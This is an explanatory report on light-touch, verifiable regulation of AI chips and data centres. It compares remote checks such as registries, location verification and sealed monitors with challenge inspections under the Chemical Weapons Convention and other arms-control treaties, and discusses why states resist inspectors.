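# Light-touch verifiable regulation of AI hardware as an alternative to intrusive inspection

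## What has to be checked when AI hardware is regulated?

Light-touch verifiable regulation of AI hardware is a family of proposals for using chips and data centres to check whether developers of powerful AI follow a rule. The checks should reveal little else about the work done on that hardware. The rule might come from a government overseeing its own companies or from an agreement between rival states. An older method, used in arms control, is to send inspectors to the other side's bases and factories. Light-touch proposals would rely mostly on remote measurements, cryptography and monitoring devices, with few visits.

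### Chips, data centres and models

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and analysts often convert mixed chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare clusters. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk put the price of an H100, or of its predecessor the A100, at $10,000 to $40,000. A leading model does not fit on one chip, so developers install thousands of chips in a data centre, a building with a heavy power supply and cooling, and cable them together to exchange results constantly.

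AI chips can train models or run them. Training uses large amounts of text, images or other data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster for months, whereas an operator can split inference into small jobs across many sites. The same chips can do either, so a regulator cannot tell from the number of chips which one they are being used for.

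A chip count sets an upper limit on the computation that can be done in a given time. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and an H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> of them a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would therefore perform about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A real training run achieves less, often under half, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Regulators can use this calculation to convert a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a rule applies, into a number of chips running for a number of weeks.

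In its 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, argued for regulating AI through its hardware. Nobody, including developers, can yet examine the inside of a model and reliably verify its workings to an outsider. Chips are easier to check. Frontier training can't be done without them, since it needs vast computing power, which had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are detectable because they take up space and draw power. Chips can also be counted, and suppliers can withhold them, unlike data and algorithms, which are easily copied. The Board added that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a checking system would need the consent of relatively few firms.

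But the Board also noted that states compete for chips because suppliers can withhold them, and that developers can avoid awkward rules at home by renting computing power in another jurisdiction.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND and its partners, considers whether a regulator could account for electricity or algorithms instead of chips. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm takes up almost no physical space. The paper concludes that accounting for chips is less intrusive.

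### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complies, such as a company or a government answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier checks compliance and could be a regulator, a rival state or an international body. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks as a third party.

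Suppose the rule is that nobody may widely deploy a model trained above some compute threshold until it has passed a test for helping people make biological weapons. The prover begins with a declaration of which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The verifier then has four claims to establish:

1. The prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims. A cheat might submit a harmless model with an invented history in place of the one it really trained.
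2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rule demands. A truthful declaration can still describe a breach, for instance when a prover openly lists a model that never took the test and hopes nobody will notice.
3. Known data centres have no unexplained use. A cluster might spend two months on the declared model and a third month on a secret one.
4. There are no hidden clusters. These could occupy an unlisted building, or an unlisted hall in a familiar one, or they could consist of many scattered groups of chips under one owner's control.

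Any large use of chips is either in the declaration or missing from it, so there is no large breach if everything in the declaration is true and lawful and nothing is missing.

A cheat needs to breach only one claim, however, and will pick the one where detection is least likely. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the chances of catching a breach of each claim, the chance for the whole system is roughly the smallest of the four. For example, a verifier who would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters has about a 20% chance of catching a determined cheat. The approximation ignores the cost of cheating (a secret data centre is expensive) and the possibility of spreading one breach thinly across several claims. To guard against such spreading, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, for example checking each claim at half the scale that the overall rule covers.

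This arithmetic matters for light-touch regulation because a device on a declared chip can report a lot about that chip but nothing about undeclared chips.

The four claims also cover only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking smaller uses would require more precise instruments and would mean covering modest clusters and even consumer machines. Baker and colleagues accept that this leaves a gap, because a dangerous deployment may not need to be large. The gap grows as chips improve and better algorithms get more from each one. Checks tied to a fixed amount of computing power can therefore give people time to prepare defences, but they cannot hold a capability back permanently.

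Verification can confirm that a model stayed under a threshold, but it does not show whether the threshold was sensible. Finding a breach also does not stop it. The IAEA, for example, mainly refers apparent breaches to states through the UN Security Council and leaves the response to them.

### What counts as light-touch

No law or treaty defines "light-touch", and writers on AI have focused on different burdens. The Asterisk essay called in 2023 for a "lightweight regulatory regime", meaning one that covered only the largest and riskiest projects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more concerned that a state disclosing the location or number of its chips might also reveal other strategic information.

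To address both concerns, a check can be defined as light-touch to the extent that it reveals little beyond whether the prover complies, needs little physical access, and places little burden on law-abiding users in expense, delay or slower machines. Verifiability is a separate requirement: the verifier must not have to take the prover's word. The two requirements can conflict, since a bare promise is the lightest arrangement but gives the verifier no way to confirm compliance.

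Five kinds of check, running roughly from light to heavy, compare as follows.

| Check | What it reveals beyond compliance | Physical access | Cost to lawful users | Does it rest on the prover's word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whatever the form asks for | None | Paperwork | Yes, unless someone else can confirm it |
| Remote location check | The rough position of each chip | None | Software changes and a network connection | No, if the chip's secret key is safe |
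| Sealed monitor | Selected readings, such as power use | Installation, then occasional checks of the seal | The device and its upkeep | No, if the verifier can trust the device |
| Routine visit | What inspectors see on an agreed tour | Scheduled entry | Staff time and preparation | Partly, since the prover can prepare |
| Challenge inspection | Possibly secrets unrelated to the suspicion | Short-notice entry to a site the other side names | Disruption and the work of shielding secrets | No, within the limits of what inspectors may see |

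The UN Scientific Advisory Board said that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Self-reporting is stronger when two parties with different interests must report the same event. The Board described a scheme, which it judged technically feasible, in which a developer notifies an authority before a large training run and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. The Asterisk essay had proposed a similar scheme, along with a registry of chip owners based on the serial numbers manufacturers already put on their products. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips at the time, so regulators would have had few sources of new chips to monitor.

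Remote location checks verify only where chips are, but they have an immediate use. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as a key proposal for enforcing export controls against smugglers. A sealed monitor can go further and report how hard a group of chips is working or how much data passes between them. A power meter cannot identify the computation, which protects the prover's secrets but also limits what the verifier can learn.

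Some useful checks, such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, do not fit on this scale. Baker and colleagues count them among the methods closest to being ready for use, because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know of a breach and whether those people are willing to talk.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require safeguards against the diversion of exported AI chips and allows both light and heavy checks. Possible mechanisms are facility inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) noted that one mechanism would be enough and that the Commerce Department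 would choose it. The word "verification" in the bill therefore does not determine how intrusive the check would be or how much it would rely on a company's word.

### The rules in December 2026

US export licences are the main binding rules on AI hardware. Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence for advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. This is roughly equivalent to 760 H100s. The requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and no device measures how the chips are used. The Chip Security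 Act could add such measurement, but it was not yet law when negotiators put it into the annual defence bill on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary set of commitments on model safety and company oversight, and its milestones do not cover chips. Its signatories Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No known treaty obliges one state to let another check its AI chips. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent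 and credible oversight", but international regulation still "appears distant", according to the Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera.

### The short answer

Light-touch checks can replace much of the work of inspectors when a government oversees companies within its reach, because reports, registries and location checks require comparatively little new technology and the government can still send inspectors. They cannot yet do this between rival states. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around both built-in chip features and attached monitors until there has been much more research and testing. Experts disagree on how far off that is, with estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief ranging from two years and tens of millions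 of dollars to "total impossibility". Even perfect devices would not solve the problem of hidden data centres. For rivals, it is more realistic to expect remote checks to handle routine monitoring and make visits rarer, while each side keeps the right to demand a visit when the readings are inconsistent.

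## How do challenge inspections work, and what is their record?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, has the most detailed rules for demanding an inspection on a rival's territory. It took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. The treaty's agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely inspects plants that members have declared. A challenge inspection can go to any site on a member's territory, declared or not, at the request of a single other member. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes it as a "safety net" against secret production. An AI agreement would need something similar for hidden data centres.

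No state is known to have asked for a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty took effect.

### From request to report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets the timetable.

A state that suspects a violation can first ask the accused state for an explanation, which is due within ten days. This step is optional, and it is risky because it warns a violator to remove the evidence. Participants made this point at a May 2002 workshop in Washington, recorded in Tucker's volume, where 28 specialists from eight countries talked through a hypothetical inspection.

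The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 member states. The accuser must name the accused state, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of site, and the suspected breach, with the grounds for suspicion. There is no set standard of proof. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Because an absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection, the workshop participants thought a veto extremely unlikely.

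The Director-General then tells the accused state which site the team will visit, at least 12 hours before the team arrives. No inspector may be a national of either the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state may send an observer. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the final report must mention the refusal.

Next the two sides settle the perimeter. The accuser proposes a line at least 10 metres outside any building. The accused can accept it or propose another line that encloses all of the first. A wider line keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, but it also gives a cheating state more ground to hide things. If the two sides can't agree, the accused state's line becomes final.

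Inspectors watch the exits while they wait. They may photograph traffic, search departing vehicles within limits, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars. During one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a shift change, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

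These are the main time limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, converted to hours.

| Step | Limit in hours | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state answers an optional request for clarification | 240 | Receipt of that request |
| Director-General acknowledges the inspection request | 1 | Receipt |
| Council may vote to stop the inspection | 12 | Receipt |
| Accused state learns the location | At least 12 before | Team's arrival at the point of entry |
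| Accused state begins logging vehicles that leave | 12 | Arrival at the point of entry |
| Accused state accepts the perimeter or proposes another | 24 | Arrival at the point of entry |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 (24 at a declared site) | Arrival at the point of entry |
| Talks on a disputed perimeter end | 72 | Arrival at the site |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 | Arrival at the point of entry |
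| Inspection ends, unless both sides extend it | 84 | Start of the inspection |
| Team submits a preliminary report | 72 | Return to its base |
| Accused state receives the draft final report | 480 | End of the inspection |
| Team submits the final report | 720 | End of the inspection |

The 108 hours are made up of 36 allowed for travel and 72 for negotiating the perimeter. With the minimum 12 hours' notice added, a state can learn which site the inspectors want 120 hours, or five days, before it has to let them in. At a declared chemical plant the total is only 39 hours: 12 of notice, 24 to reach the perimeter and at most three for a briefing. The procedure is therefore slowest at undeclared sites, which it was created to inspect. Five days would be ample time to erase a data centre's logs, but trucking thousands of chips past watched gates would be much harder.

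Whether the accused may always use the full 108 hours is disputed. Tucker notes that the US Defense Department regarded this as an absolute right, although the treaty also calls for access "as soon as possible".

After the inspection, the Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. It can recommend measures to the full membership and examine whether an abusive accuser should pay some of the costs.

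### Managed access

Once inside, inspectors negotiate with the accused state over which rooms they enter and what they do there, under rules known as managed access. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit a chemical test to showing whether banned substances are present. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a sensitive area.

In return, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to allow as much access as it can and to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has shielded does not violate the treaty. The host might, for example, lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable.

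Another option is random selection, in which the host opens only some of its rooms and the inspectors pick which. In the hypothetical case at the 2002 workshop, inspectors could enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If one room contained a violation, they had a one-in-three chance of choosing it. If three rooms did, the chance of choosing at least one of them was about 74%. The method suits a row of identical storage bunkers, any of which might hold the same thing. Several participants thought it unsuitable for a laboratory and would have let the inspectors walk past the open doors of all the rooms before choosing.

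The rules were also written for inspections in which a site's computers are incidental. A chemical inspector can do the job with the servers covered and the screens blank. In a data centre, the inspector has come to check the servers themselves, so an AI treaty could not simply copy this list of shielding measures.

The workshop participants concluded that managed access mostly serves the host. Inspectors may suggest a technique and can reject one they find inadequate. But heavy shielding makes them suspicious, and a case can end with the two sides still disagreeing about how much access would have settled it.

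### What practice runs showed

Tucker lists eight countries that have rehearsed challenge inspections on their own territory: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the British trials, which took place at government sites. His main finding was that some form of access is possible in even the most sensitive building if the host prepares carefully. This is encouraging for inspections of commercially or militarily sensitive AI hardware, but the trials mainly tested whether a host could guard its secrets rather than whether inspectors could catch a well-prepared cheat.

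Much depended on how people behaved. When hosts were too helpful, British inspectors grew suspicious and felt they were being led. In one exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had secret instructions to gather intelligence, and the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. In a Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard.

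These exercises used teams of about ten. The workshop scenario was designed to test a larger inspection, with 30 inspectors sent to a 700-acre chemical complex of some 50 structures. The scripted host follows the letter of the treaty. It makes the team wait the full 108 hours, sends the workers home and refuses to let inspectors sample some suspicious drums. With the workers gone, nobody can find the keys to several buildings. The inspectors find no banned chemicals and leave with unanswered questions, and the host demands compensation for a "frivolous" accusation. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how a real inspection would end, but each of these moves seemed plausible enough for the experts to spend three days on the exercise.

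Laboratory work would take up much of the 84 hours. The OPCW estimated that a team could analyse at most five to seven samples on site. Software that hides the host's trade secrets would also hide any new poison not on the treaty's lists, so a suspicious sample of that kind would have to go to an outside laboratory. The agency did not recruit forensic computing specialists at the time, and inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed.

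The participants advised against expecting conclusive evidence of a violation. They reasoned that a violator would probably refuse entry to the room containing such evidence, because obstruction would do less political damage than being caught. Inspectors could hope to find a pattern of discrepancies, and their report would also describe how far the host had cooperated.

### The limits in American law

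A treaty right to inspect also has to work under the host's own laws. If a private owner in the United States refuses entry, inspectors need a criminal warrant stating the place and purpose of the search, and a site with three unwilling owners requires three warrants. Most other countries did not require a magistrate's warrant, according to Tucker. The treaty allows for warrant requirements by letting a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. In a data centre, the building and the chips may well belong to different companies, so an inspection could require more than one warrant.

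The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the US President refuse an inspection that the President judges may threaten national security interests, and it forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. The power to refuse is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which allows a host country to shield secrets during a challenge inspection but obliges it to permit the inspection. If the United States wanted similar exemptions in an AI agreement, it should expect China to ask for them too.

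### Why no state has used one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, dated 7 July 2025, confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. News coverage through November 2026 mentions no later request, even though there is now an obvious candidate for one.

That candidate is Sudan, whose army reportedly used chlorine in 2024 during the country's civil war. In April 2025 the United States announced its finding that Sudan had used chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, Sudan denied the allegation and complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW, on whose Council Sudan sat. In allAfrica's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*, Human Rights Watch called for an investigation, including by challenge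 inspection. In its March 2026 *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, the United States instead asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and munitions and to work with the OPCW.

Pressure on Sudan grew in September 2026, when The Washington Post described documents pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Former OPCW officials separately interviewed eight witnesses and found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not establish that chemical weapons were the cause. Weapons experts told the Post that settling the matter would require access to sites and witnesses, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). The National (2026) pointed out that any member could demand that access and that Sudan could not simply refuse. Yet on 23 November the OPCW's head said only that some members had asked for clarification under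 Article IX and that the agency had offered Sudan technical help, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet.

The war may explain some of this caution, because inspectors would have to work in a combat zone. But states were just as reluctant to request inspections in peacetime. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations by 2002, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018) reports that the United States also accused Iran of failing to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs. Neither country requested an inspection over these accusations.

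The workshop participants mostly thought that no challenge inspection had taken place because requesting one was politically risky. Many governments would take a request made without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face", and the accused government might demand an inspection in return. Disuse has also increased the risk, because the first inspection would attract the world's press and people would expect it to expose a violation. Participants would have liked to see one or two challenge inspections a year, so that a request would seem ordinary.

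A state that requests a challenge inspection risks embarrassment if its accusation is false, and even a correct accusation may be impossible to prove in 84 hours. The state must also give some grounds for its suspicion, and the participants expected anything shown to the Council to leak. If its evidence comes from spies or intercepted calls, it may prefer to protect its sources and impose sanctions on its own. The United States did much the same with Sudan, announcing sanctions without publishing its evidence.

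*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This is plausible, but the paper gives no examples, and the chemical weapons record cannot confirm it because nobody has requested a challenge inspection of a state without a patron either. A patron would also struggle to block an inspection formally, since it would need 30 other votes on the Council. It would have to exert influence by penalizing the accuser through trade, aid or diplomatic support.

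Members also have gentler options. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom without any member invoking the challenge procedure. But the agency cannot start an investigation on its own authority. It told its Council in October 2025 that only member states can act on credible allegations of use (OPCW, 2025).

Disuse has practical effects too. According to the OPCW, by 31 May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. A quarter of members had not issued, promised or waived the required two-year visas. The agency also lacked standing arrangements for getting aircraft at short notice. Any of these gaps could delay an inspection, though not necessarily prevent it.

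The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but the fact that the right has never been used is not evidence either way. The repeated accusations suggest that the threat has not deterred everyone, and that governments will tolerate unresolved suspicions for decades rather than demand an inspection.

### Residents, quotas and permanent monitoring

Other arms-control agreements avoid the need for an accusation by making visits routine. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, watching every truck that left to check that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. The arrangement was highly intrusive but narrow in scope. Inspectors only had to look for an object too large to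 smuggle out in a car, which they could do mostly from the factory gate, whereas an AI model can leave a building over a cable.

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's declared sites without alleging a violation. Visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in early 2026 without renewal, according to an overview of disarmament by Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. Quotas like this remove the stigma from a visit, but they depend on both governments continuing to cooperate.

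Negotiators also have to agree on how many inspections to allow. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, which he presented as a favour to help President Kennedy win over the US Senate. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty the three countries signed that August did not ban underground tests, so it needed no visits.

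Seismology could not settle the argument over how many inspections were enough. Suppose that a country has 100 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 53% chance. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Good intelligence would improve these odds, but deciding whether they are high enough to deter cheating or reassure senators is a political judgment, and any quota of visits to data centres would require the same judgment.

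The IAEA relies on permanent monitoring. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, with cameras and seals that stay in place between visits. Of the older systems, this is the closest to light-touch verification of AI hardware, although the agency still sends inspectors. It took decades to negotiate, and such negotiations can fail, as talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention did in 2001.

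### What the Uppsala data can show

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre built a dataset of how arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015 are verified. Two teams used it in April 2026 to look for lessons for AI. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements in *Who Watches?*. In treaties between two parties, 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) had the parties inspect each other directly. In treaties with more members, 53% did, and the rest used a body created by the treaty or an existing outside organisation.

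Institutions run only 21% of all mechanisms in the data but account for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. If each challenge verification corresponds to one mechanism, about 43% of institutional mechanisms provide for challenges, compared with 5% of those in which states inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues infer that credible institutions matter when relations are hostile.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied the same 99 mechanisms, though they count 33 treaties. They found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Two-party treaties relied more on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with these means come from two-party treaties.

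The 95% figure is so lopsided that a few coding errors would barely change it. The challenge figure is much weaker, because the institutions' share would fall from 69% to 54% if the coders had classed two of the 13 cases differently. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent of one another, since negotiators often wrote several into the same treaty and reused language from earlier ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the remote-monitoring ratio without the counts, and a few elaborate systems could account for much of it.

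The data also describe what treaties provide for, which may differ from what inspectors did. The Chemical Weapons Convention would look impressive in such a table because it has a strong institution and a right to inspect anywhere, but nobody has used that right. A count of provisions can't show that institutions are better at catching cheats, or that remote monitoring works better than visits. Treaties with many members may simply need a permanent staff, which may find cameras cheaper than travel.

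The AI agreement people most often imagine is between the United States and China. A bilateral deal built mainly on remote checks would have little precedent, because past two-party treaties have nearly always relied on the parties' own inspectors, and remote monitoring has mostly developed under international bodies. The two governments would have to bring in an outside institution or find a way to trust devices that one had installed on the other's territory.

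## Why would inspectors in data centres be resisted, and what could they not see?

A government can have reason to refuse inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) suggests another motive, which was Saddam Hussein's own security. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and his Special Security Office, both plausible places to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

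The access that shows a state is complying also shows a rival where that state is vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspecting a data centre that serves both commercial customers and the military would raise the same problem.

### Two conditions for an agreement

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between two states, one that might secretly arm and one that might monitor it. An agreement requires monitoring that is likely enough to catch cheating that the first state has no incentive to cheat. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would do better by attacking, or by building up its own arms, than by keeping the agreement.

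In simplified form, let *a* be the level of access, *p*(*a*) the chance that it exposes a breach, *P* the penalty for being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. Let *S*(*a*) be the harm to the inspected state from the secrets it gives away, and *B* the value of the agreement to that state. Then:

- detection deters cheating when *p*(*a*) × *P* > *G*;
- the inspected state can tolerate the access when *S*(*a*) < *B*.

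In an invented example, a state would gain 50 units by cheating on an agreement and lose 100 if caught, so the chance of detection must be above 50% to deter it. The agreement is worth 45 units to the state. Satellites and spies alone would catch a breach 10% of the time. Full access by ordinary inspectors would raise that to 90%, but would also expose secrets worth 100 units. Detection and exposure both rise in a straight line with access. A narrower check would catch just as many breaches but expose half as much.

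| Access | Chance of detection | Deters cheating? | Security cost, ordinary inspection | Tolerable? | Security cost, narrower check | Tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | No | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 20% | 26% | No | 20 | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 40% | 42% | No | 40 | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| 60% | 58% | Yes | 60 | No | 30 | Yes |
| 80% | 74% | Yes | 80 | No | 40 | Yes |
| 100% | 90% | Yes | 100 | No | 50 | No |

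The basic case for light-touch verification between rivals is that a state will accept more access when the check is narrower. Deterrence requires more than 50% access, but the state will allow ordinary inspectors less than 45%, so no level works for both sides. With the narrower check it will accept anything below 90%, so the two sides can agree on any level between 50% and 90%.

A harsher penalty would help too. If the cheat stood to lose 200 units, a 25% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and ordinary inspectors would need only about 19% access. But the threat has to be believable, and proposals for AI agreements are often vague about it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, does not specify what response would follow detection.

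*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that deterrence also weakens if a cheat can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction. In the example, 60% access catches 58% of breaches, for an expected penalty of 58 units. If the cheat can explain away a third of those detections, the expected penalty falls to about 39, which is less than the gain from cheating. Punishing every technical fault as a breach would be no better, because false alarms would soon cause the agreement to collapse.

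Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring exposed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely allow as much monitoring as the other side required. In an online appendix, they show that their main results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can. The trade-off should be milder between a government and its own companies, because a regulator might leak a firm's trade secrets but is not planning for a war against it.

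In the first round of talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed a narrower check, with access to a single missile factory. It also devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The security risk of inspection therefore fell, partly because the equipment improved and partly because Soviet leaders changed their minds about what they had to lose.

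Coe and Vaynman support their theory with case studies of Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a later book by Vaynman argues that domestic politics also matters, because uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

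### Technologies that mix civilian and military uses

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies weapons technologies by two features. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would learn.

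Vaynman and Volpe compiled 29 case histories covering 24 technologies. In five cases, the technology was widely used in both the economy and the military, and its civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart. They call this combination the "dead zone". The five cases were cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The only notable agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of inspections.

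The convention took effect in 1975, and negotiators spent more than six years trying to add a verification protocol before the talks failed in 2001. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors would have had to look closely at ordinary factories, where companies kept valuable secrets. The United States rejected the draft that July, saying it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. In its view, then, the protocol failed both of the conditions above. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, that negotiators also disagreed about biodefence and export controls.

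Nuclear inspections are a useful comparison. An enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors must get close, but they learn little about the rest of the country's army or economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw a benefit in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

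Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They mean AI software, whose military purpose may be hidden in its code. Their data exclude technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so the data do not directly cover AI chips. Daley puts large clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A rule on how many chips a site may hold is closer to the silo case, because the hardware is bulky and countable, while a rule on what the chips may compute is closer to biotechnology.

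### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

To check whether a training run stayed under a threshold, Daley writes, a monitor might ask for the chip inventory, the layout of the network, usage records, network traffic and details of the training work itself. With enough access, an inspector could learn about:

- **Model weights.** A rival that copied them would have the finished model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.
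- **Algorithms.** Code and logs show how a developer prepares data, divides work among thousands of chips and recovers from failures. A rival could copy those methods without taking the model.
- **Customer data.** A cluster that answers requests handles its users' documents and questions. Those users may be companies or governments that never agreed to an inspection.
- **Military use.** The same hall may run intelligence analysis or weapons research. Even learning which buildings do such work would help an enemy choose targets.
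- **Capacity.** Chip counts, network links and outages indicate how quickly a state could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

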